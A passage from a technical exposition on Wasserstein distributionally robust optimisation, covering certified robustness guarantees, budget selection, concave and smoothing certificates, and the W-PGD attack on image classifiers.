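The agent pushed a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An episode ended after 400 steps, or sooner if the pole fell too far or the cart strayed too far from its starting point. The reward was e^(−|β|), where β is the pole's angle from the vertical. Sinha and colleagues stored Q in a table with 30 values for the angle and 15 for its rate of change. They left the Q term out of the adversary's problem, so the adversary's changes to the transitions do not depend on Q and standard convergence results for Q-learning still apply.

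They trained both agents in the original environment and tested them after changing the mass or length of the pole by a factor of 2, or gravity by a factor of 5. The table gives the average episode length over 1,000 trials, with standard errors.

| Environment | Regular agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 ± 0.1 | 400.0 ± 0.0 |
| Light pole, long pole or weak gravity | 400.0 ± 0.0 in each | 400.0 ± 0.0 in each |
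| Heavy pole | 150.1 ± 4.7 | 334.0 ± 3.7 |
| Short pole | 245.2 ± 4.8 | 400.0 ± 0.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 ± 2.3 | 398.5 ± 0.3 |

The gains in the three harder environments are far larger than the standard errors. The 400-step limit hides any difference in the easier ones. The adversary may have helped by making training more like the harder environments, which were less stable than the original. If the cost is squared distance, minimising e^(−|β|) + γc(s, ŝ) tips the pole slightly further from the vertical at every step, so the robust agent trained on a pole that fell more readily.

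The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the perturbations may have encouraged it to explore more, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not compare the agent with other robust agents, because they saw no well-defined equivalent of ε for methods such as the fast gradient method in this setting. The results therefore do not show whether a simpler change, such as random pushes on the pole during training, would have worked as well.

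### The reviews and later tests

In *An early overview of ICLR2018*, the blogger prlz77 (2017) ranked the paper by Sinha and colleagues, then anonymous, first by review score among submissions to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Every reviewer gave it a 9, while the average across 979 submissions was 5.23. Sinha and colleagues presented the paper as a talk at the conference.

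The technology site Packt Hub gives the paper's total review score as 27 out of 30, but also says reviewers complained that some key claims seemed inaccurate and that the paper lacked comparisons with proper baselines. That is hard to reconcile with unanimous scores of 9. The complaint may have come from a public comment, which the conference's review site also allowed. The final version includes competing methods trained for the infinity norm, but no experimental comparison with the certified defences based on convex relaxation that it cites. The title changed from "Certifiable Distributional Robustness" to "Certifying Some Distributional Robustness", which describes the guarantee more accurately.

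*Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) later compared WRM with a newer method, using PGD attacks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For attack budgets below about 0.2, WRM was only slightly worse than the newer method, and in one two-class CIFAR-10 task it was no worse. For larger attacks it made clearly more errors. The comparison comes from the newer method's developers, but it agrees with Sinha and colleagues' own finding that WRM is competitive against small perturbations and less so against larger ones.

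One likely reason is WRM's inner search. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that this search is a special case of a family of methods that add random noise to each gradient step. WRM sets the noise to zero, so its search follows a single path from the original image. When the penalty is small, WRM may therefore train on perturbations much weaker than the worst ones, which leaves the model less prepared for a strong attack.

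## Choosing the budget, and how much data the guarantee needs

A transport ball around the training sample can allow for sampling error, which is the mismatch between the sample and its population. It can also allow for a change in the population itself, such as an attack or a new scanner. Sampling error shrinks as the modeller collects more data, so a budget for it should shrink towards zero. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.1 can still do so however many images the defender collects, so a budget for attacks should not depend on the sample size n. Birrell and Shen divide earlier statistical guarantees in the same way, with a shrinking radius to protect against overfitting and a fixed one for adversarial training.

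One ball can cover both if it is large enough. In this section P₀ is again the empirical distribution of n examples, and P_true is the population. For a p-Wasserstein distance W_p and any new distribution P, the triangle inequality gives

W_p(P, P₀) ≤ W_p(P, P_true) + W_p(P_true, P₀).

Covering both sampling error and an attack requires adding their radii, not their budgets. If the cost is squared distance, the budget is the radius squared, so radii of 0.1 for sampling error and 0.3 for an attack give budgets of 0.01 and 0.09. Covering both takes a radius of 0.4, which is a budget of 0.16 rather than 0.10. Sinha and colleagues avoid this sum by putting the sampling error in a separate term.

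### A ball that contains the population

The most direct way to cover sampling error is to make the ball large enough to contain P_true with high probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that, if the data have light tails, a radius of order n^(−1/max(2, d)) is enough, where d is the dimension of the data. The worst-case loss over the ball is then at least the population loss for every θ at once. This holds however many parameters the model has, because whether the ball contains P_true doesn't depend on the loss.

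The drawback is that n^(−1/max(2, d)) shrinks more slowly with n as the dimension d rises above 2. The table gives its value, ignoring constants, for a sample the size of the MNIST training set.

| Dimension d | Value at n = 60,000 | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 0.026 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.90 | about 10³⁰ times |
| 784 | 0.99 | about 10²³⁶ times |

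A better proof cannot remove this problem, because high-dimensional samples are far from their populations. Suppose that images have 784 pixels, each independently uniform between 0 and 1, and measure distance by the largest change in any pixel. The images within distance s of a given training image fill at most a fraction (2s)⁷⁸⁴ of the space. For s = 0.49, these regions around 60,000 training images together cover less than half of the space, so at least half the population lies further than 0.49 from every training image. A 1-Wasserstein ball around the training data must therefore have a radius of at least about 0.25 to contain the population. An adversary with that radius could turn about half of all images into the same plain grey image, since no image is more than 0.5 away from it.

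Real images are much less spread out than this. For bounded data, the rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, which can be far below the number of pixels. But a modeller rarely knows that dimension, and even a dimension of 10 gives a slow rate.

A further obstacle for classifiers is that the label-preserving cost makes the transport cost between two distributions infinite unless their class frequencies match exactly. If sevens make up 10% of the population but 10.1% of the sample, no ball of finite radius around the sample contains the population.

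### The profile function

Blanchet and colleagues ask less of the ball. Let θ* be the parameter vector with the lowest expected loss under P_true. They require only that the ball contain some distribution for which θ* is optimal, whether or not that distribution is P_true. If the loss is convex and differentiable in θ, then θ* is optimal under P exactly when the average gradient is zero. The smallest budget that makes a given θ plausible in this sense is the *robust Wasserstein profile function*

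R_n(θ) = inf { W_c(P, P₀) : E_P[∇_θ ℓ(θ; Z)] = 0 }.

If ρ is the (1 − α)-quantile of R_n(θ*), the parameters with R_n(θ) ≤ ρ form a confidence region for θ* at level 1 − α. In the linear and logistic models that Blanchet and colleagues study, the distributionally robust solution also lies in this region, because the minimum over θ and the maximum over P can be exchanged.

Estimating a mean shows how much this saves. With squared error as the loss, θ is optimal under P when P has mean θ. The cheapest way to give the sample a new mean is to shift every point by the same amount, so with the p-th power of distance as the cost,

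R_n(θ) = |sample mean − θ|^p.

If the data have standard deviation 1 and n = 10,000, the sample mean lies within 0.0196 of the true mean about 95% of the time. A radius of 0.0196 is therefore enough, which is a budget of 0.00038 for squared distance.

The same calculation works for vectors. With 60,000 points whose 784 coordinates are independent standard normal variables, the sample mean is typically √(784/60,000), or 0.11, from the true mean in Euclidean distance. A typical new point is about 36 from its nearest neighbour in the sample, so the ball would need a radius of at least about 36 to contain P_true, even though shifting the sample by 0.11 is enough to correct its mean.

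Blanchet and colleagues prove that the radius is in general of order 1/√n as n grows with the dimension fixed, so the budget is of order 1/√n for p = 1 and 1/n for p = 2. They assume that the cost is the p-th power of a norm, that the gradient ∇_θ ℓ(θ*; Z) has finite variance and varies smoothly with the data, and that moving data points can change the average gradient in every direction.

For linear regression they turn this into a recipe. Suppose that the labels are fixed, the cost is squared distance, and the noise is normal and independent of the inputs. Then the limit of nR_n(θ*) is at most

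(π/(π − 2)) · ‖V‖²,

where V is a normal vector with mean zero and covariance matrix E[XXᵀ], and the norm is the one in the cost. (Their formula for general noise e prints (E[e])² where (E|e|)² must stand.) One simulates V many times, takes the 95% quantile η of this expression, and sets ρ = η/n. Nothing in the recipe depends on the size of the noise.

With 100 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, distance measured by the largest change in any input, and n = 10,000, this gives √ρ ≈ 0.058, which is also the penalty weight of the square-root lasso. With 1,000 inputs it gives 0.067. A separate theorem shows that this growth is slow, of order √(log d / n), as long as (log d)² is small compared with n. In experiments, Blanchet and colleagues found that the method performed about as well as cross-validation, which refits the model for many penalty weights.

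With a budget chosen this way, the lowest worst-case loss is within a constant times 1/√n of the lowest population loss, with a limiting probability of at least 1 − 2α. This result does not bound the population loss of every θ. It also relies on convexity. In a neural network, parameters with zero average gradient may not be the best ones, so R_n(θ) can no longer be interpreted as the smallest budget that makes θ plausible.

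### Bounds for finite samples

The profile function does not show what happens at a given sample size n. In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Rui Gao returned to the aim of bounding the population loss for every θ, but without requiring the ball to contain P_true.

If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, its average over n examples typically differs from the population average by an amount of order K/√n, in any dimension. The worst-case expected loss over a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius r exceeds the average loss by Kr if the loss approaches its steepest slope far from the data, as the logistic loss does. A radius of order 1/√n therefore compensates for the sampling error of every such loss, although the population distribution may be far outside the ball.

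To make this precise, Gao assumes a *transportation-information inequality*: for some constant τ and every distribution Q,

W_p(Q, P_true) ≤ √(τ · KL(Q‖P_true)),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For p = 1 this is equivalent to E[exp(a‖Z‖²)] being finite for some a > 0. Bounded data always satisfy it, with τ equal to twice the squared diameter of the space. For a single θ, the inequality yields

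E_P_true[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + K√(τt/n)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). For p = 2 the root mean square of the gradient norm replaces K, up to a term of order 1/n. That can be much smaller, but the loss must have a Lipschitz gradient and P_true must satisfy a stronger condition, which holds, for example, if its density is strongly log-concave.

Covering all θ at once brings back the size of the model. For k parameters in a set of diameter B, Gao's radius for p = 1 is

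r = √(τ(t + k log(1 + 2Bn))/n),

and the worst-case loss then bounds the population loss up to a remainder of order 1/n. The dimension of the data has left the exponent, but the number of parameters has entered the constant. For a network with a million parameters and 60,000 images, B = 1 and distance measured by the largest pixel change, r is about 20, although no two images are more than 1 apart. Reducing r to 0.1 would take about 4.6 billion images. Moreover, the loss cannot approach its steepest slope at infinity if pixel values have limits, so for images the theorem bounds the population loss by the average loss plus Kr and not by the worst case over the ball.

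For linear models with a limit on ‖θ‖, Gao obtains a much better result by using a finer measure of complexity that treats losses with small slopes separately. The radius is of order 1/√n and does not depend explicitly on the number of inputs, but it contains a constant that is at least the mean squared length of the input vector. If each extra input makes that vector longer, as extra pixels do, the radius still depends on the number of inputs through this constant.

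### Guarantees at a fixed radius

In adversarial training the radius stays fixed, and the useful guarantee is that a model trained against the worst case around the sample also does nearly as well as possible against the worst case around the population. Lee and Raginsky proved such a bound, of order 1/√n, for bounded data and bounded Lipschitz losses. Birrell and Shen point out that one of its error terms contains the factor r^(−(p−1)), which is 100 for p = 2 and r = 0.01. The duality theorem suggests that this factor comes from the range of possible penalties. The loss rises by at most Kr over the ball, so the best penalty γ* can be as large as Kr divided by the budget r^p, which is K·r^(−(p−1)). When the ball is small, a proof that uses the dual must therefore control the sampling error over a very wide range of penalties.

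Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick treat both a shrinking and a fixed radius. For bounded data and smooth losses, they show that with a radius of order 1/√n, the worst-case loss around the sample bounds the population loss from above with high probability, with no remainder term. Birrell and Shen note that Azizian et al.'s conditions on the loss become more restrictive when the radius does not shrink.

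Birrell and Shen's own theorems, from March 2026, remove the dependence on r. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and β and is Lipschitz in the input, and that finite transport costs are at most M. They cover the cost for the pointwise adversary with radius δ, and softer costs that start to rise at δ. As γ grows, the robust surrogate for any of these costs approaches the largest loss within distance δ, so all large penalties give nearly the same surrogate and the proof needs a finite grid only for the smaller ones. With probability at least 1 − exp(−2ε²n/β²), the lowest worst-case loss around the sample exceeds the lowest one around the population by at most 2D_n + ε. The same bound holds with sample and population exchanged. A second theorem shows that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−ε²n/(2β²)), the trained model's worst-case loss around the population exceeds the lowest possible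 by at most 4D_n + ε plus any optimisation error.

The term D_n depends on the covering number of the losses. For the pointwise adversary, with β = 1, k parameters in a unit ball and a loss that changes by at most 1 per unit of parameter change,

D_n ≤ 24√(2k/n).

Pushing 2D_n below 0.1 takes about 460,000 examples per parameter, or 460 billion images for a network with a million parameters. The closed form is loose, and evaluating the underlying integral numerically reduces the requirement to about 100,000 examples per parameter, which is still impractical. Birrell and Shen make the comparative claim that moving from ordinary to robust training hardly weakens the statistical bounds, and their result supports it.

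They also prove the first guarantees for *transport-regularised divergences*. Here the adversary first reweights the sample into some distribution η and then moves η to P, and both steps draw on one budget:

inf over η of { D_f(η‖P₀) + W_c(P, η) } ≤ ρ.

This lets training put more weight on the hardest examples as well as perturb them. The theorem covers only classification, and its error is of order √(log n / n) for suitable costs. The theorem also requires enough examples of every class, since the adversary may put nearly all the weight on the class with the highest loss.

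The choice of divergence strongly affects the constants. Let q be slightly below the frequency of the rarest class. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the range of the functions that the proof must control grows by a factor of at least e^M/q, while for the divergence with f(t) = (t² − 1)/2 the factor is M + 1/q. With q = 0.05, these expressions are about 54 and 21 when M = 1, and about 440,000 and 30 when M = 10.

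### Limit theorems for adversarial risk

The bounds so far are pessimistic because they have to hold for any population that meets their conditions. A central limit theorem gives the actual spread of the estimate instead. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, September 2026) proves two such theorems. Both concern the lowest penalised worst-case error that any measurable rule for assigning class probabilities can achieve. The labels are fixed, and the cost is a strictly convex function of the displacement that grows faster than linearly, such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1.

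One theorem shows that the difference between the risk computed from n samples and its expectation, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution as n grows. The variance of that distribution is the variance of the best classifier's robust surrogate across the population. If the surrogate has a standard deviation of 0.3, the computed risk fluctuates by about 0.003 when n = 10,000.

Averaging over many examples makes the computed risk stable, but its expectation can still be well below the population value. In high dimensions, images of different classes in a finite sample tend to be far apart, so an unrestricted classification rule can separate them even if the classes overlap in the population. Kim and Kwon's bound on the excess risk of the trained classifier reflects this, falling only as n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3.

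In their other theorem, they smooth the sample by adding noise to each input, and compare it with the population smoothed in the same way. This removes the bias, but the result describes the risk for noisy images. Both theorems assume that the dual problem has a unique solution, which Kim and Kwon prove when there are two classes and the densities meet certain conditions.

The pointwise adversary's cost changes too abruptly for this theory to apply. Kim and Kwon place three equally likely classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), measure distance by the sum of the coordinate changes, and let the adversary move points by up to 1. All three classes can reach the origin, where no classifier can tell them apart, so the lowest error is 2/3. If the point (−1, 0) moves outwards even slightly, its class is out of reach of the others and the lowest error drops to 1/3. A quantity that jumps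 like this need not converge as the sample approaches the population.

Kim and Kwon leave neural networks and losses other than the 0–1 loss to future work. Sinha and colleagues' bound on held-out test data is still far more useful for a trained network at realistic sample sizes.

### Measuring a real shift

A modeller cannot use these theorems to work out how far future data will move. For a deliberate attack, the budget is an assumption about the attacker, and the training data contain no information about it. The penalty can at least have a clear meaning. With Kim and Kwon's cost (distance/ε)^p and a penalty of 1, a move longer than ε is penalised by more than 1, which is the most the adversary can gain by causing an error. A penalty of 1/ε^p on the ordinary p-th power of distance has the same effect.

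One can estimate the shift between two known sources, such as two hospitals, by computing the transport cost between their samples, but that cost includes sampling error. In the normal example with 784 coordinates, two samples of 60,000 points from the same population would be about 36 apart. One can compare the result with the distance between two samples from a single hospital, but this may not reveal a small shift.

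Paired data avoid this problem. If both hospitals scan the same 400 patients, the average cost over the pairs estimates an upper bound on the transport cost, as the embedding in a Brownian path did for the insurer's claims. If costs lie between 0 and 1, adding 0.06 to the average gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, whatever the number of pixels. The modeller still has to assume that these patients are representative and that the next hospital's scanner differs no more than this one did.

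Sometimes the size of the budget follows from the measuring instruments. Suppose that a clinic's blood pressure readings have errors with a standard deviation of 5 units, its weight readings have errors of 0.5 kilograms, and everything else is exact. Let the cost be

(change in blood pressure / 5)² + (change in weight / 0.5)²,

and infinite if anything else changes. Each term averages 1 under these errors, so a budget of 2 covers the shift from exact to measured values. If the cost used raw units instead, the same errors would require a budget of 25.25, and the adversary could spend nearly all of it on weight, moving it by about 5 kilograms for every patient.

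Images have no such natural units. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 has a squared Euclidean cost of 7.84, and turning eight pixels from black to white has a cost of 8. The brighter image shows the same digit, but eight white pixels in the right place might close a gap and make it look like a different one. A Euclidean budget of 8 covers both changes for every image, and no budget can allow the brightening while excluding the extra stroke by a wide margin. The two changes are easier to separate by the largest change to any pixel, which is 0.1 for the brightening and 1 for the stroke.

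The transport cost can also compare features, such as the values inside a trained network, instead of pixels. A lighting change that barely affects the features then has a low transport cost, so a moderate budget covers many natural shifts. The same choice works badly against tampering. An adversarial example changes the pixels slightly but changes the network's internal values a lot, so its transport cost is high, and the ball might exclude exactly the attacks that the defender is worried about.

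The softer transport costs that Birrell and Shen study change the meaning of the budget ρ again. Moving a point by up to δ has zero cost, so a budget of zero still allows the full pointwise attack, and ρ limits only movement beyond δ.

The modeller must decide separately how to handle differences in class frequencies. If 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 12% at another, a label-preserving cost makes the transport cost between the hospitals' distributions infinite, even if their scanners are identical. The modeller can assign a finite cost to label changes, or use a transport-regularised divergence, which can account for the different disease rate by reweighting the data without changing the images.

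## Bounds for networks whose loss is not smooth enough

The certificates described so far need the true value of the robust surrogate φ_γ, but a search can fail to find it in ReLU networks, or in smooth networks when the penalty is small. One can still bound the worst-case loss above and below. A proven limit on how much the loss can rise as an input moves gives an upper bound. The expected loss under any distribution within the budget gives a lower bound, so every successful attack provides one.

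Labels stay fixed throughout this section. The p-Wasserstein ball around the data has radius r, so the budget is ρ = r^p.

### The Lipschitz bound

Suppose that the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance d. Take any distribution P in the 1-Wasserstein ball of radius r, and let π be a transport plan from P₀ to P whose average distance is at most r. Then

E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − E_P₀[ℓ(θ; Z)] = E_π[ℓ(θ; Z) − ℓ(θ; Z₀)] ≤ K · E_π[d(Z, Z₀)] ≤ Kr.

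The worst-case loss is therefore at most the average loss plus Kr. The same bound holds for every order p, because a ball of higher order with the same radius is smaller. The argument involves no search, and the bound is often exact for the linear models discussed earlier.

K is hard to find for a deep network. The usual method is to compute a constant for each layer and multiply the constants together. A ReLU layer has constant 1, and a linear layer's constant is the norm of its weight matrix. With ten linear layers of norm 2, the product is 1,024, so the bound allows the network's outputs to change by up to about 102 when the input moves by 0.1.

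The product of the layers' norms usually overstates the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (10x₁, 0.1x₂), and the next multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together return the original input and have constant 1. Kumar and colleagues consider the extremely large constants of deep networks the main weakness of earlier Wasserstein guarantees.

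Even the exact K can give a loose bound. K is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, including far from the data, and Kr keeps growing with r after a bounded loss has reached its maximum. The error rate has no finite K, because the 0–1 loss jumps at the decision boundary.

### Concave certificates

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces the straight line Kr with a curve. For each example zᵢ, let Gᵢ(t) be the most that the loss can rise when zᵢ moves by at most t, and let G(t) be the largest of these values over all examples. Let C be the lowest concave function with C(u) ≥ G(u^(1/p)) for every u ≥ 0. Then for finite p

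worst-case loss ≤ average loss + C(r^p).

The bound follows from Jensen's inequality. Moving an example by a distance d raises its loss by at most C(d^p). Because C is concave, the average of C(d^p) is at most C evaluated at the average of d^p, so a transport plan whose average of d^p is at most r^p raises the expected loss by at most C(r^p). The baseline must be a finite dataset, but the loss need not be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz, the distance need not satisfy the triangle inequality, and the inputs may be unbounded.

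By the duality theorem, this bound is exact for a dataset with one example. Minimising the dual objective over γ then amounts to finding, among the straight lines that lie above G(u^(1/p)), the one with the lowest value at u = r^p, and that value is C(r^p). The bound is also exact if all examples have the same growth function Gᵢ.

The cliff-shaped loss on which gradient ascent failed earlier, 1/(1 + e^(−20(z − 1))) with all the data at 0, illustrates the improvement. The transport cost is now plain distance. The steepest slope is 5, so at r = 0.1 the Lipschitz bound is 0.5. The gradient-norm approximation is practically zero because the loss is flat at 0. The concave certificate is 0.083, which is the exact worst case, reached when the adversary moves 8.7% of the probability by 1.155, to the top of the cliff. At r = 0.5 the certificate is 0.41 and the Lipschitz bound is 2.5, although this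 loss never exceeds 1.

Chu also gives a lower bound, in which every example receives the same share of the budget. The adversary moves a fraction (r/t)^p of each example's probability by a distance t ≥ r. The transport cost is at most r^p, and the example's expected loss rises by (r/t)^p Gᵢ(t). Choosing the t that maximises this increase for each example, then averaging over the examples, gives the bound.

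For the error rate, Gᵢ jumps from 0 to 1 at the distance where example i first becomes an error. In the earlier dataset of five equally weighted points at distances 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 from the error region, a budget of 0.04 gave a worst-case error of 50%. Chu's lower and upper bounds for the same budget are 34.4% and 60%. The upper bound treats every point as if it were as close to the error region as the closest correctly classified point, so with a budget of 0.1 it reaches 120%, when the true worst case is 68%.

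Computing Gᵢ for a network is as hard as finding the worst adversarial example. Chu therefore works layer by layer, using a concave function F(t) called an *adversarial score*. If a layer's input moves by t from any starting point, its output moves by at most F(t). Two consecutive layers with scores F₁ and F₂ have the combined score F₂(F₁(t)). A single tanh unit has the score 2 tanh(t/2), which is 1.93 at t = 4, where the Lipschitz bound is 4.

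This method gains less than that example suggests. For a layer of n tanh units and Euclidean distance, the score is 2√n tanh(t/(2√n)). With 16 units, its value at t = 4 is 3.70, compared with 4 from the Lipschitz constant alone. The curve helps only when the layer's input moves by a distance comparable with √n. Softmax, normalisation and, for bounded inputs, attention layers also have curved scores. But in Chu's list, the scores of linear layers, ReLUs and cross-entropy are straight lines with the Lipschitz constant as slope. For an ordinary ReLU classifier trained with cross-entropy, the layer-by-layer score is therefore a straight line whose slope is the old product of Lipschitz constants.

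The gain is clearest for losses that have no Lipschitz constant. For example, the square root of the absolute residual is infinitely steep at zero, but it rises by at most √s when the network's output changes by at most s.

Chu measured tightness on a small regression problem: predicting the shortest travel time to Madrid's city centre from the coordinates of 1,000 random points in the city's road network. The neural network had two layers of 16 tanh units and used the absolute error as its loss. For radii up to 0.001, the adversarial score was always below the Lipschitz bound, and clearly so during training. The gradient-norm approximation fluctuated more. Chu compared the three quantities with one another but not with the true worst-case loss, so the experiment does not show how much slack remains. A second experiment, on MNIST, measured the difference between training and test accuracy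 and did not certify any classifier.

### Accuracy guarantees from random noise

One can change the classifier so that a limit on its growth holds automatically, instead of looking for a limit for a given network. Kumar and colleagues did this in 2022 with *randomised smoothing*. Before classifying an input x, the user adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The prediction is then random, and h̄(x, y) is the probability that it equals the correct label y.

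Two inputs that lie close together produce noisy inputs that are hard to tell apart. For inputs at Euclidean distance t, the total variation distance between the two noise distributions is

ψ(t) = erf(t/(2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function. No event can differ in probability by more than ψ(t) between the two distributions. This includes the event that the network answers correctly, so h̄ changes by at most ψ(t), whatever the network's weights. Since ψ is concave, Jensen's inequality again carries the limit from single inputs to distributions:

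accuracy under P ≥ accuracy under P₀ − ψ(r)

for every P within 1-Wasserstein distance r. The structure is the same as in Chu's later theorem, but here the concave function comes from the noise and has a formula. The table gives ψ(r), the number of percentage points that the guarantee subtracts from the accuracy.

| Noise σ | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 68.3 |
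| 0.5 | 8.0 | 19.7 | 38.3 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 9.9 | 19.7 |

More noise reduces the subtraction but makes the images harder to classify. On a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, noise with σ = 0.25 typically has a Euclidean length of about 14, far more than any shift in the table. The guarantee also applies only to the randomised classifier, not to the same network without noise.

The method takes little computation because only the average accuracy matters, so one noisy copy of each test input is enough. A smoothing certificate for a single input, by contrast, requires many noisy copies of that input. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 test images are enough to estimate the accuracy under P₀ to within 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence.

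Kumar and colleagues also apply the noise to the parameters of an image transformation instead of the pixels. A colour shift, for example, multiplies each of the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to its own parameter, then rescales the image. The distance between two images is the size of the parameters that turn one into the other, or infinite if no parameters do. A small budget then covers colour changes that are very large in Euclidean distance, but not a colour shift combined with even one other altered pixel.

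On CIFAR-10 they certified accuracy under shifts of colour, of hue, and of brightness and saturation. For small hue shifts, the certified accuracy nearly matched the measured accuracy of a network trained with noise. It often exceeded the measured accuracy of a network trained without noise. The measurements used random shifts, so an adversary could have lowered both networks' accuracy further.

### An attack that shares its budget

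For lower bounds on the worst case, one needs an attack that can move some images further than others. Bai and colleagues built one from the gradient-norm expansion, which also yields a distribution that attains the worst-case loss to the same accuracy. Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the loss gradient at image i, and let Υ be the q-th root of the average of gᵢ^q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Image i moves in its most damaging direction by

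r · (gᵢ/Υ)^(q−1).

For example, if p = 2, r = 1 and two images have gradient norms 1 and 3, then Υ = √5 and the images move by 0.45 and 1.34. The average squared distance is exactly 1.

One such step generalises the fast gradient method. The multi-step version, which they call W-PGD, works as follows.

1. Compute the loss gradient at the current version of every test image, and from these gradients the average Υ.
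2. Move each image in its most damaging direction by a small step, scaled by (gᵢ/Υ)^(q−1).
3. Measure the transport cost of all the changes together, and scale them by a common factor to keep the altered dataset within the budget.
4. Repeat, 50 times in the experiments.

Measuring the transport cost exactly requires finding the matching between original and altered images with the lowest total cost. To save time, Bai and colleagues instead pair each image with its own altered version. This never understates the transport cost, so the attack stays within the budget.

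The choice of loss matters more when images share an attack budget than in a pointwise attack. Cross-entropy has large gradients at images the network already misclassifies, so much of the budget goes into increasing the loss on those images. Bai and colleagues instead use a loss based on the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. They set this loss to zero for misclassified images so that these use no budget. The resulting loss, ReDLR, is a rectified version of the existing DLR loss.

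They tested CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to withstand pointwise attacks. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, for the pointwise figures. The table gives average accuracy.

| Limit on the perturbation | AutoAttack, pointwise | W-PGD, order 2, cross-entropy | W-PGD, order 2, DLR | W-PGD, order 2, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, r = 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
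| Euclidean, r = 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

An order-2 adversary is at least as strong as a pointwise one with the same radius, so if accuracy is higher under an order-2 attack than under AutoAttack, the order-2 attack has used its budget poorly. Only ReDLR brings accuracy clearly below the pointwise figure, by 12 to 14 percentage points.

Robustness to pointwise attacks does not reliably predict robustness to this attack. At r = 8/255, the network listed as Chen2020Adversarial keeps 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the 49.3% of Engstrom2019Robustness. Under the order-2 attack, Chen2020Adversarial keeps 29.7% and Engstrom2019Robustness keeps 41.9%. The attack may have come closer to the true worst case for one network than for the other.

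### Estimating robust accuracy from the loss

Bai and colleagues also derive a quick estimate of how far accuracy can fall. Let V(r) be the worst-case loss, and let a and b be the average losses on correctly and incorrectly classified images before any attack. Turning a typical correct image into a typical error raises its loss by b − a, which suggests that

fall in accuracy ≤ (V(r) − V(0))/(b − a), approximately, for small r.

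If accuracy is 90%, a = 0.2 and b = 2.2, the average loss is 0.4. An adversary who can raise it to 0.6 should then be able to lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

But an attack need not produce typical errors. Suppose a tenth of all images lie just inside the decision boundary with a loss of 0.68, and a tiny change moves each of them across it, raising the loss to 0.70. The average loss rises by 0.002, so the formula allows a fall in accuracy of only 0.1 points, but accuracy falls by 10 points. Bai and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no attack within radius r changes the distribution of correctly classified images, or of misclassified ones, by more than a vanishing fraction of r. Taken literally, this assumption fails for ordinary data, because shifting every image by r in a harmless direction changes both distributions by about r.

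In experiments by Bai and colleagues at the larger radius r = 8/255, some networks' estimated lower limit on accuracy was higher than their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is impossible for a valid lower limit. They attribute this to the expansion underestimating V(r) at that radius. They also tried estimating V(r) with 5 or 50 attack steps, which improves the estimate but takes longer. Any attack can still underestimate V(r), so the result is still an estimate, not a certificate.

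The estimate's advantage is speed. For 100 images and the largest type of network tested, AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds, while the estimate and a matching one-step attack together took 1.46 seconds. Bai and colleagues found the estimate reliable for the pointwise adversary at small radii. For order 2, the gap between the estimate and the one-step attack varied widely across networks.

### When the loss and the error rate disagree

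Cross-entropy and the error rate lead to different worst-case distributions. As in the earlier logistic example, moving a few images deep into the error region may raise cross-entropy the most, while an adversary maximising the error rate moves images only just across the decision boundary.

With three or more labels, the network may still classify an image correctly at the point where cross-entropy is highest. Suppose an attack can move an image to either of two points. At the first, the network gives the correct label probability 0.4 and two others 0.3 each. At the second, it gives the correct label 0.49 and one other 0.51. The losses are 0.92 and 0.71, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy moves the image to the first point, where the prediction is still correct.

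Le and colleagues prove that this disagreement also affects comparisons between classifiers. Only positive multiples of the 0–1 loss, apart from a constant that may depend on the label, rank every pair of classifiers in the same order by worst-case loss as by worst-case error, for every finite dataset and every positive radius. Any other loss distinguishes between some predictions that are equally right or equally wrong, so one can build a dataset on which those distinctions outweigh a difference in the number of errors.

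Worst-case loss and worst-case error can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten labels and every image in a dataset has the same label. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the correct label probability 0.11 and each other label about 0.099 is always right, with a loss of 2.21. Another that always gives the correct label 0.49 and a single wrong label 0.51 is always wrong, but its loss is 0.71. Changing the images affects neither classifier, so these are also their worst-case losses at every radius. Le and colleagues prove a general version for cross-entropy and several other common losses. At any positive radius, a classifier with a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with a worst-case error of zero.

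This is consistent with the earlier conversion from loss to error rate, because both losses in the example exceed log 2. But the theorem shows that a lower certified loss is not by itself evidence of a lower worst-case error.

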